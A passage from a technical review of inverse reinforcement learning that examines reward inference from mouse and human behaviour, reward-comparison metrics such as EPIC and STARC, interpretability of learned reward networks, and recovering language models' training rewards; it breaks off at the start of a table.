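The second test compared the inferred reward with dopamine measured in mice. Markowitz and colleagues had filmed mice exploring an arena with no explicit rewards while recording dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, and had divided the mice's movements into short units such as grooming or sniffing. They found in 2023 that a simulated agent rewarded with the dopamine signal reproduced the mice's sequences of movements. Wu and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether a reward inferred from the movements resembles the dopamine signal. They analysed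 159 sequences, with ten kinds of movement as the states and the next movement as the action.

The means of the inferred rewards had a correlation of about 0.3 with the mean dopamine levels. The best version used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side. Its means correlated better with mean dopamine levels than a deterministic reward did, and its distributions were closer to the dopamine signal's, by Wasserstein distance, than those from Bayesian IRL.

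A correlation of 0.3 means that the inferred means account for about 9% of the variation in mean dopamine, which is more than nothing given that the program saw only behaviour. But with ten states, the formula of Cao and colleagues leaves ten numbers in the mean reward free, even for a known risk-neutral policy, so other rewards that explain the behaviour equally well could have higher or lower correlations. The match in shape is harder to interpret, because the Wasserstein distance depends on the units of the reward, which behaviour does not fix. A prior with roughly the right width would also score well without any data from mice. Wu and colleagues justify the skew-normal family by saying that dopamine signals lean left, but they then describe the recorded distributions as often leaning right and having several peaks. A skew-normal distribution can lean either way but has only one peak.

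The third set of tests used simulated robots. Half-Cheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step it ran above a speed limit. Wu and colleagues trained risk-averse experts on such rewards, recorded 10 trajectories from each, and compared methods that learn from recordings alone. The table gives average scores under the true reward over five runs.

| Method | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
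|---|---|---|---|
| DistIRL, normal rewards | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Behavioural cloning (predicts the expert's actions) | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE (matches expected returns) | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Offline ML-IRL (maximum entropy, with a learned model) | 826 | 192 | 240 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

DistIRL came close to the expert on all three. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison puts Offline ML-IRL at a disadvantage, because it learned its dynamics model from data on risk-neutral behaviour. On Half-Cheetah with an ordinary deterministic reward, Offline ML-IRL scored 11,231 and DistIRL 7,779, although DistIRL reached 11,239 when given the same additional data.

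An ablation that removes one ingredient at a time on Half-Cheetah gives the best evidence about what makes the method work. The scores run from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best.

| Reward | Critic | What the loss compares | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Quantiles | Whole return distribution | 1.00 |
| Distribution | Mean only | Whole return distribution | 0.67 |
| Distribution | Mean only | Means | 0.33 |
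| Distribution | Quantiles | Means | 0.22 |
| Single number | Mean only | Means | 0.22 |
| Single number | Quantiles | Means | 0.00 |

With a reward distribution and a quantile critic, going back to comparing means lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.22. The effect of the critic is less certain, because the results of the version that scored 0.67 varied a lot between runs. No version combined a single-number reward with the full comparison of returns, so the table does not show what the reward distribution contributes on its own.

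Wu and colleagues also varied the assumed risk measure. Half-Cheetah scored 3,540 when the learner averaged the worst 5% of outcomes, 3,384 for the worst half and 2,851 for the worst 90%. With a strongly risk-seeking measure it scored 445. They conclude that the method tolerates a moderately wrong choice, and for imitation that seems fair. For interpretation it is less reassuring. In the single-choice example, moving from the worst twentieth to the worst half nearly doubled the inferred spread, and here the same move costs the imitator only 4% of its score. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence that the assumed attitude to risk is right, and these tests did not report how the inferred reward changed. (The 3,540 is also puzzling. The main results give 3,469 for what appears to be the same set-up, and 3,540 is their figure for the expert, so one of the two may be a slip.)

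On Half-Cheetah, DistIRL's estimated mean return had a correlation of 0.92 with the true mean return, and its estimates of the variance and higher moments were much closer to the expert's than Bayesian IRL's were. These results are evidence about total returns, and many assignments of spread to individual steps add up to the same total. DistIRL also treats the reward distributions of different states and actions as independent, which the paper lists as a limitation. This assumption could fail in a real robot, where one worn joint could make many movements unreliable at once.

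### Return distributions with an ordinary reward

The last row of the ablation represents an approach that is "distributional" only in the third sense. *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) trains a critic to estimate quantiles of the return, then averages them into an ordinary Q-value. The policy maximises this average plus entropy. The reward is a single number for each step, computed from the Q-values by subtraction, as in IQ-Learn. The quantiles are used to make learning more stable, and the reward does not include the spread they record.

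What is new about the reward is its penalty. Some earlier methods pulled the reward towards +1 on the expert's steps and −1 on the learner's. Karimi and Ebadzadeh replace these fixed targets by two numbers, $\lambda^{E}$ and $\lambda^{\pi}$, that move during training:

$$\mathbb E_{\rho_E}\big[(r-\lambda^{E})^2\big]+\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\big[(r-\lambda^{\pi})^2\big]$$

Each target follows the average reward of its own group. Once the targets match those averages, the penalty equals the variance of the reward across the expert's steps plus the variance across the learner's. The penalty therefore favours a reward that is nearly constant along the expert's path. This is a sensible way to stabilise training, but a strange assumption about what an expert wants. In the two-room example, it would penalise the room reward because that reward differs between the rooms.

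Karimi and Ebadzadeh tested RIZE on four simulated robots with 3 and 10 demonstrations. It was the only method they tried that reached the expert's level on the humanoid, though the chart behind this claim shows the best quarter of episodes. The score of 0.00 in the ablation by Wu and colleagues does not directly contradict this result. They tested a stand-in with the same kind of reward and critic, trained on recordings of a risk-averse expert, while RIZE gathers new experience as it learns. In RIZE's runs with 10 demonstrations, the rewards for the expert's steps and the learner's steps settled at steady values. Karimi and Ebadzadeh report that these rewards became similar as the learner came to behave like the expert, much as they do in GAIL.

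## Comparing and probing rewards when the right answer is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the true reward and can check a learned reward against it. Most studies do this indirectly, by training a new policy on the learned reward and measuring how much true reward the policy earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues call this the *rollout method* in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and argue that it can make a good learned reward look bad or a bad one look good.

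A policy may do badly under a correct reward because training failed, and it may do well under a wrong reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. Similarly, the log-policy reward passes in the original two rooms but fails once the buttons are swapped.

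The policy that an adversarial method trains alongside its reward is even weaker evidence about that reward. Gleave and colleagues ran AIRL in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. AIRL's own policies scored −5.4 with a state-only reward and −5.1 with a reward on states and actions, about the same as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards, in the same maze, scored only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps AIRL's own policy took, but not for the steps an untrained agent takes. Fu and colleagues had reported better results for the state-only reward, so its success in this maze seems to depend on details of the training.

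### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing the two reward functions directly, without training anything. Subtracting one from the other would not work, because potential shaping can make equivalent rewards look very different. Their distance, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), first removes the shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

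The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of state $s$, it lowers the reward of every step that leaves $s$. The average $\mathbb E[R(s,A,S')]$ falls by the same amount, so subtracting it cancels the change. The other two averages cancel the potential of $s'$ and any constant.

The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting functions over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. EPIC is a *pseudometric*, which is a metric except that two different rewards may be at distance 0.

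We can compute this for the two rooms, drawing rooms and buttons uniformly for the averages. The canonical room reward for staying in the right room is 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every step that ends in the right room gets this same value, and every step that ends in the left room gets −0.25. The log-policy reward averages −0.724 in both rooms, so its canonical form is the reward plus 0.724. This is 0.25 for the buttons the expert usually presses and −0.25 for the other two, whichever room the button leads to.

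In the original rooms, the buttons the expert usually presses are exactly the ones that lead right, so the two functions agree on all four transitions and the distance is 0. When the buttons are swapped, the functions disagree on all four and the distance is 1. If we draw the room, the button and the next room independently, the functions are uncorrelated and the distance is 0.71.

The same calculation works for every reward that fits the expert. As before, $d$ is the gap between the rooms' soft values, a gap that the demonstrations do not determine.

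| Reward | Original transitions | Uniformly drawn transitions | Swapped transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d=-1$ (entering the right room, with a charge for leaving) | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| $d=0$ (log-policy reward) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| $d=1$ (room reward) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $d=3$ (leaving the right room above all) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

On the original transitions, EPIC cannot distinguish any of these rewards from the true one. The last row shows that testing in one new environment can also miss a difference. The reward with $d=3$ is at distance 0 in both layouts, and an agent that plans with it heads right in the swapped rooms. But if the wiring is faulty and each button has the other's effect a third of the time, the agent heads left, although heading right is still optimal under the room reward. Only the uniformly drawn transitions reveal any difference between the two rewards.

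### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and $G_{R_A}$ is expected return under $R_A$, then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*)-G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*)\le\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

Here $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the reward, and $K$ measures how well the sample of transitions covers what the two policies do. At any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than $K$ times as likely as it is in the sample. If the sample omits a transition that one of the policies uses, no finite $K$ exists and the guarantee doesn't hold. We therefore cannot conclude anything about the swapped rooms from a distance of 0 on the original transitions.

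The bound is loose. For the two rooms with uniformly drawn transitions, $K$ is 8 and the bound multiplies the distance by at least 181. No policy can lose more than 1 there, so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.006.

The distance was more useful in experiments than the bound suggests. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one on three samples of transitions: one from an agent moving at random, one from an expert and one from a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

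| Reward | Distance, random agent | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
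| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance correctly predicted which would train good agents, with every sample. The researchers designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the test fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near a spot behind the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random agents seldom reach that spot and experts almost never do, so both samples gave a distance near 0 for a reward that trains a bad agent. The mixture revealed the problem because its trajectories often got round the wall and then left the expert's route. The researchers knew where Mirage's fault was, but with a reward from a real application, nobody can be sure that the sample includes the place where it goes wrong.

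### STARC and its objection to EPIC

A family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) follows the same three steps but takes the dynamics into account. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, require the first step to remove $S'$-redistribution as well as shaping, so that only a reward's average over next states counts. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy $\pi$, such as pressing buttons at random, and compute

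$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)\big]$$

with next states drawn from the real dynamics. This is the advantage of each action over the policy $\pi$. The second step divides the result by its length, and the third measures how far apart the two results are. With ordinary straight-line length, the distance runs from 0 to 2. For the room reward and the log-policy reward, it is 0 in the original rooms and 2 in the swapped ones.

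Their guarantee covers any two policies, including ones that are far from optimal. If $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\cdot\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $J_1$ is expected return under $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant that does not depend on the rewards. There is also a matching lower bound. If the distance is large, some switch that looks harmless under $R_2$ really does lose a corresponding share of the available return under $R_1$. A distance of 0 therefore means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse (2025), in a summary also titled *STARC*, concludes that nobody can do much better, because any two pseudometrics with both bounds agree up to constant factors.

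The objection to EPIC is that its bound measures loss against the size of the reward function, whereas STARC measures it against the range of available returns. The size can be huge even when the range is small. For example, two rewards could both give −1,000,000 for pressing button a in the left room and arriving in the right one, which is impossible in the original rooms. On every other transition, one is the room reward and the other is its negative. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, yet their EPIC distance on uniformly drawn transitions is below 0.000001 because the shared penalty is so much larger than the other rewards. EPIC's bound still holds, since the penalty also enters $\|R_A\|_2$, but it is too loose to be informative.

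EPIC can also overstate the difference between two rewards. The room reward ranks policies identically in the original rooms with or without that million, but the EPIC distance between the two versions is 0.78 on uniformly drawn transitions.

The second complaint can reasonably be answered. The transition is possible with the buttons swapped, so the difference matters to someone who plans to use the reward elsewhere. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to be independent of the dynamics for this reason. They also point out that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, because all policies earn the same where actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing one environment. Skalse and colleagues advise using the dynamics of the deployment environment, which works if the user knows them. The first complaint is harder to answer, because the EPIC distance can be tiny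 even when there is a complete reversal.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 combinations of the three steps on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance built in the most similar way. With one choice of norm, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples, the estimate for two rewards that differed only by shaping was 0.90 instead of 0. It was 1.38 for an unrelated reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite, so the estimates were in the right order but their absolute values meant little.

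### Rewards for steps that never happen

Impossible transitions are a worse problem when rewards are learned, because a network outputs a value for any input. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No training data resemble this, so the network's value for it is arbitrary, and EPIC's averages include such values. Their alternative, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment. When the rewards were learned, DARD predicted policy performance much better than EPIC in two simulated environments. Skalse and colleagues object that one of DARD's averages can still include impossible transitions and that DARD has no regret bound.

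DARD suits environments whose dynamics will stay roughly the same. If its model describes only the original buttons, it helps little when the buttons are swapped. On the original transitions, it also gives a distance of 0 between the log-policy reward and the room reward.

Missing transitions cause a related error. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and end cell, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, simulated a constant reward with random shaping, which EPIC should always reduce to the same number. EPIC did this when the sample contained every transition, but its results had a standard deviation of 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing. Their own distance, SRRD, adds averages over transitions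 that are in the sample, and its results varied less.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify agents from rewards that IRL had inferred for them. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than under the older distances. This is a sensible use when there is no true reward to compare with. It shows that the inferred rewards reflect distinctive features of each agent's behaviour, as a log-policy reward also would.

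### Probing a reward network

A distance measures how much two reward functions differ but doesn't explain why. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to find out what reward networks compute, and believed they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to rewards. They trained each network on an expert's transitions labelled with the true reward instead of using IRL. This should be easier than inferring the reward from behaviour.

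Michaud and colleagues' first environment was a small grid, represented as an 11 × 11 grey image. A goal block appeared in one of two corners, and the agent received a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. They computed a *saliency map*, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which shows where a small change would alter the reward most. Computing the true reward requires the image before the step, to locate the goal, and the image after it, to check whether the agent is there. The map showed that the network responded almost entirely to the image after the step.

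This suggested a different rule, that the reward is 1 whenever no goal is visible. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so the two rules agree on all the training data. Michaud and colleagues checked with *counterfactual inputs*, images they made by hand:

- With no goal anywhere in the image, the output was close to 1, when it should have been 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0, when it should have been 1.
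- With many goals, it was clearly negative.

They then trained agents in a version of the grid with goals in both corners. The network's outputs were now wrong almost everywhere, yet agents that learned from them did about as well as agents that learned from the true reward. Reaching a goal was still the best thing to do, because covering one goal left one visible and gave a reward of about 0, while standing elsewhere left two visible and gave slightly less. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would make the learned reward fail. If the grid contained an object that removed every goal when touched, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to it.

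The Atari experiments used *occlusion maps*, which blur one patch of the screen at a time and record how much the network's output changes. In Breakout, the network responded mostly to the ball. In Seaquest, it responded mostly to the score display, because the score changes at the same moment as the reward. The Breakout score changes one step later, so it could not help predict the reward. When the score was removed from the screen, the outputs stayed correct in Breakout but became noisy in Seaquest.

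| Game | Score on screen | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Yes | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout | No | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | No | 934 | 540 |

The Seaquest reward lost its main cue, but its agent still earned 58% of what an agent with the true reward earned on the same screen. The Breakout reward responded to the ball, as it should, but its agent earned only 35%. The maps identified what the networks depended on but did not predict which reward would train the better agent. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the methods treating all changes in output alike, even though multiplying every reward by ten changes no decisions and swapping the best and second-best states can change them a great deal.

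### Simplifying a reward before reading it

When many rewards are equivalent, people can look at the simplest one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search over potentials to find the shaped version of a learned reward that minimizes a chosen objective. One of their objectives is the average absolute reward, which favours functions that are zero in most places. The other is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions. No formula captures everything that makes a function readable, so they suggest showing people the best result for each objective.

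Jenner and Gleave first took simple rewards in a 10 × 10 grid, such as 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and obscured them with shaping, some of it random. Their method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It helped much less with learned rewards. A reward fitted to preferences still looked noisy, though the goal was somewhat easier to see, and a reward that AIRL had learned from demonstrations stayed unreadable. They conclude that if shaping cannot turn a learned reward into the true one, the learned reward is not just a more complicated version of the true reward.

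Despite these successes, a simplified reward can be easy to read and still mislead, as the two-room example shows. If we simplify the log-policy reward by minimising its average absolute value on the four original transitions, we get −0.33 for staying left, 0.33 for staying right and 0 for both moves. This seems to describe an expert who likes the right room, but it is not the room reward, whose average absolute value is three times as large. On the swapped transitions, the simplified function gives −0.5 for entering the right room and 0.5 for leaving it. Simplifying has preserved the log-policy reward's behaviour everywhere, including its failure after the swap, which a person who looked only at the original transitions would not notice.

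Jenner and Gleave mention two further limitations. Equivalent rewards can be easier or harder to learn from, so in practice, training on the reward people read may produce a different policy from training on the one the agent uses. Also, a user who knows that some dynamics will never change could safely simplify the reward more than shaping allows.

More recent work tries to make the reward readable from the start. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward as commented program code. One such reward, for the simulated robot Hopper, lists bonuses and penalties on numbered measurements of the robot's state. The reasons given in the comments are that a measurement is typically negative for the expert or often positive for the learner. Like GAIL's discriminator, the code therefore separates the expert's data from the learner's, which doesn't necessarily describe what the expert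 wants.

The comments also need checking. One describes a line as a bonus for negative values of the first measurement, but the line adds twice that negative value, which lowers the reward. A person who trusted the comments alone would get the sign wrong. Anyone who reads code can find this error in a minute, but it would be harder to find in a network's weights.

Researchers have also begun to apply IRL to language models to obtain rewards they can inspect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL as a tool for probing the opaque rewards used to train such models. *IR³* (2026) fits a separate reward network to the difference between a model before and after training on human feedback. The network learns to pick out the trained model's reply from a set of replies that otherwise come from the earlier model. Under the method's assumptions,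 its score for a reply is a constant for each prompt plus a multiple of the logarithm of how many times more likely training made that reply. This is a log-policy reward measured relative to the earlier model. Probing the network can show what training changed, such as a preference for long replies, but *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can induce the same policy, so the original training reward may have been different.

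### Using the tests without a true reward

Suppose someone doesn't know the true reward but has the log-policy reward as a network that takes the room, the button and the next room as inputs. Saliency would show that the next room has no effect on the output. Counterfactual inputs would confirm this, since pressing a in the left room gives −0.974 whether the agent stays or moves. The person could then predict, without training an agent, that the reward will not adapt when the buttons are swapped, but couldn't conclude that the reward is wrong, because the expert may simply like those buttons.

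Both methods depend on someone trying the right input. Michaud and colleagues warn that a clean result can give a false sense of security, and a saliency map only describes the effect of small changes to the chosen inputs. A distance does account for what matters for behaviour, but it needs a second reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from several learning methods and placing more trust in large clusters. However, on the original transitions, all rewards that fit the expert are at distance 0 from each other, so the fact that they cluster is no evidence that any of them is correct.

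Disagreement between candidate rewards is more useful. Once shaping is removed, the room reward and the log-policy reward differ only on steps that the original buttons cannot produce. An observer considering both rewards would therefore know to watch the expert in a layout that allows those steps.

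## Rewards inferred from animals, people and language models

Nobody knows the true reward of a mouse or a maintenance manager, so researchers can't use EPIC or STARC to compare a learned reward with it. Evidence for an inferred reward then has to come from behaviour held out from fitting, behaviour after something changes, or a separate measurement, such as a brain recording. For the two rooms, we can work out how much each kind of evidence would help an observer choose between the room reward and the log-policy reward.

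| Test | If the room reward is right | If the log-policy reward is right |
|---|---|---|
| More presses in the same rooms | Goes right 62.2% of the time | Goes right 62.2% of the time |
| A charge of 1 for each press of button b | Goes right 41.2% of the time from the left room and 83.8% from the right | The same |
| Swapped buttons | Goes right 62.2% of the time | Goes right 37.8% of the time |
| A direct measurement of the reward at each step | Higher for both presses in the right room | Higher for the two presses that lead right |

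Predicting held-back behaviour cannot distinguish between rewards that fit the expert, because every such reward has the same soft-optimal policy. It is still useful for ruling out rewards with the wrong policy and detecting models that have only memorised their data.

The charge on button b doesn't distinguish the two rewards either. They differ by potential shaping, and subtracting the same charge from both doesn't change that difference. Since the buttons still lead to the same rooms, both rewards still have the same soft-optimal policy. Only changing where the buttons lead gives them different policies. A correct forecast with the charge in place does support the rest of the model, such as its discount factor. An observer who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0 would predict 37.8% and 81.8%.

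A separate measurement could settle the matter if we knew what it measured. A popular theory holds that dopamine signals a prediction error, $r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. If $r$ is the room reward and $V$ is its soft value function, this error equals the log-policy reward. So if the theory is right, a dopamine recording that matched the log-policy reward, in a study like the mouse comparison described earlier, would not be evidence against the room reward.

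### Animals whose goals change

Most IRL methods assume that an animal has one reward for the whole recording, but a thirsty mouse that has just drunk probably wants something else. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) lists fatigue, satiation and curiosity among the things that change an animal's goals. In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward drift over time:

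$$r_t(s)=\sum_k \alpha_k(t)\,u_k(s)$$

Each $u_k$ is a fixed map that assigns a reward to every place in the environment, and the weights $\alpha_k(t)$ change gradually. Ashwood and colleagues applied this model to two groups of mice, one short of water, as they explored a labyrinth. Knowing which mice were thirsty gives the interpretation a little support from outside the model. If a map that rewards the water spout matters only for the thirsty group, the difference has a known cause.

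*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models an animal's reward as switching between goals, such as finding water, resting and exploring, rather than drifting gradually. The method, SWIRL, also lets the reward and the policy depend on the animal's past behavior, because earlier work had found that mice base new decisions on past rewards and choices. Ke and colleagues report that SWIRL outperformed models that ignore this history on both simulated and recorded animal behavior.

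That is good evidence that history affects the animals' behaviour, but weaker evidence for the particular goals, because a reward that can switch between modes is as ambiguous in each mode as a fixed reward. Suppose an expert in the two rooms goes right 62.2% of the time for an hour and 37.8% afterwards. Its liking for the right room may have turned into an equally strong dislike, or it may have swapped one habit of pressing buttons for another. Both explanations predict its presses equally well.

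When the reward changes over time, the inferred reward also depends on whether the animal expects the change. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) recovers the reward at time $t$ by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, and computes that value assuming the reward at time $t$ will stay the same. But suppose the right room gives a reward of 1 until noon and nothing afterwards, and the expert knows this. On its last press before noon, the expert has no reason to prefer either room, so it presses at random. The observer would conclude that the right room already gave no reward.

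That method was tested first on simulated tasks with known rewards, then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. The inferred rewards were checked by looking at the values, which could be computed only where the states were discrete, so the rewards of freely moving mice have no such check. For any of these models in a maze, moving the water would be a better test, because a mouse that wants water will look for a new route, while one that repeats rewarded turns will end up where the water used to be.

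### Bus engines and school subsidies

Economists have more practice with tests of this kind because, as Rawat and Rust note, they prioritize predicting the effects of new policies. The founding example is Rust's 1987 study, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided every month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust had about ten years of mileage and replacement records.

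He assumed that an engine with mileage $x$ has a running cost $c(x)$ that rises with mileage, and that a replacement costs a fixed amount $RC$ and resets the mileage to zero. Apart from Zurcher's private reasons, the rewards are then

$$r(x,\text{keep})=-c(x),\qquad r(x,\text{replace})=-RC-c(0)$$

Rust also fixed the monthly discount factor at 0.9999 in advance and assumed a particular distribution for the private reasons. He then estimated the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise from the data, both measured relative to the spread of those reasons. He used these estimates to compute how many engines the company would buy at prices it had never faced. He could not confirm that forecast from the records, since they contained no such prices.

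Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, did have a way to check. The Mexican government had started paying poor families to keep their children in school, and had chosen at random which villages would get the programme first. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children without using any data from after the programme began. They then used the model to predict the programme's effects, and the predictions tracked the results of the experiment. The forecast could easily have failed, so this is much stronger support for the model than a good fit to held-out data.

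However, it does not single out one reward. A subsidy is a known payment for an existing action, like the charge on button b with its sign reversed. Once the observer knows how much parents value money, all rewards that fit their earlier choices predict the same response to the subsidy. Economists can therefore forecast that response even if their normalisation assumptions are wrong. Finding out whether parents value schooling for its own sake or for what it leads to would require a policy that changes what schooling leads to.

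### Reconstructing payment fraud

In most applications, people use the reward for a practical purpose, and its success there is the only evidence they report. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 1.29 million users and 26.28 million payments from Ant International, a payment company. An action is the next payment, including its card, device, amount and delay, and the state is the history of earlier payments and whether they went through.

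He and colleagues learn a reward function for payment fraud from recorded sequences that end in a fraudulent payment. The fraud label covers only that last payment, so some of the earlier ones may be ordinary purchases by the account's real owner. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine an action with the response to the previous payment. For example, one feature equals 1 when the user switches cards but keeps the same device after a rejection. They learn the weights by matching feature averages between the recorded frauds and payments made by a simulated fraudster, whose payments a model of the company's risk system accepts or rejects.

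To interpret the result, they compare the reward for each real payment with the average reward for other payments the user could have made. In one recorded case, the high scores fell on a run of quick retries on several cards at a fixed amount, followed by more retries at a lower amount. A rule based on this pattern matched 3.95% of sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a legitimate payment.

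The practical results are fairly good. The researchers expanded the training data of the company's main detector by about 2.5% with invented frauds. The share of all fraud that fell within the 2% of payments the detector rated riskiest then rose by 1.62 percentage points. Repeating real frauds raised this share by 1.09 points, while adding frauds invented by a policy trained only to copy recorded choices lowered it by 0.36. For a detector based on decision trees, repeating real frauds worked better than adding invented ones. In a 30-day trial on live payments, the same measure rose from 40.66% to 43.85% for one detector and from 41.79% to 44.63% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and avoided $9,738 in losses.

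These figures show that the invented sequences resemble fraud closely enough to be useful, but they don't measure what the fraudsters want. The fraudsters presumably want money, while the learned reward function rewards tactics, such as trying another card after a rejection. This function has the same weakness as the log-policy reward. If the company stopped accepting small payments after a rejection, a fraudster who wants money would give up that tactic, but an agent with the learned reward function would still be rewarded for it. The company could test this whenever it changes its rules.

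### Recovering a language model's training reward

IRL was first used in language modelling to train models. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) used it to fine-tune models on example texts. Other researchers run IRL on a finished model's outputs to find out what the model was trained to do. They can test their methods by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover it, which is impossible with mice. An auditor who applied the same method to a company's model could not check the result against a known reward.

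Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a reward from a toxicity classifier. To recover this reward, they paired non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the model before training. They then fitted a linear function of the network's internal representation to score the non-toxic output in each pair higher, giving pairs in the wrong order twice the weight.

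The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. (The abstract gives "up to 85%".) This was slightly better than the training reward's accuracy on the same labels, which is encouraging as evidence about toxicity but also means the recovered reward is not a copy of the original. The researchers also chose the pairs for their toxicity, so they specified in advance which difference the method would look for. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would first have to guess what its training had changed.

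Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the saved rewards for the smaller model scored above 0.80 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, yet they assigned quite different numbers to the same sentences. Some penalized toxic sentences heavily, and others gave clean sentences large bonuses. The researchers "view the non-identifiability of rewards as a strength" because the different rewards could reflect different human preferences and a user can choose among them.

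That seems too generous, because all eight came from the same labels and the same training run, so the differences between them aren't evidence of differences between people. Some of the differences may not even matter. For example, a reward of 5 for a clean reply and 0 for a toxic one expresses the same preference as 0 for a clean reply and −5 for a toxic one, as long as the exchange ends with the reply.

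### Putting uncertainty on the reward

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept the linear reward but computed a posterior over its weights, with a normal prior centred on zero. For each prompt, they took one reply from the trained model and one from the model before training, and treated the trained model's reply as preferred. They used the same kind of formula that Knox and colleagues applied to pairs of clips. Because they treated the whole reply as a single action, there is no next state, which makes the problem easier than the two rooms. Potential shaping can then only add the same constant to every reply to a given prompt, and the constant cancels when the method compares two of them.

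The accuracy figures from this line of work measure different things, so they don't form a ranking.

| Study | Models | What the reward had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
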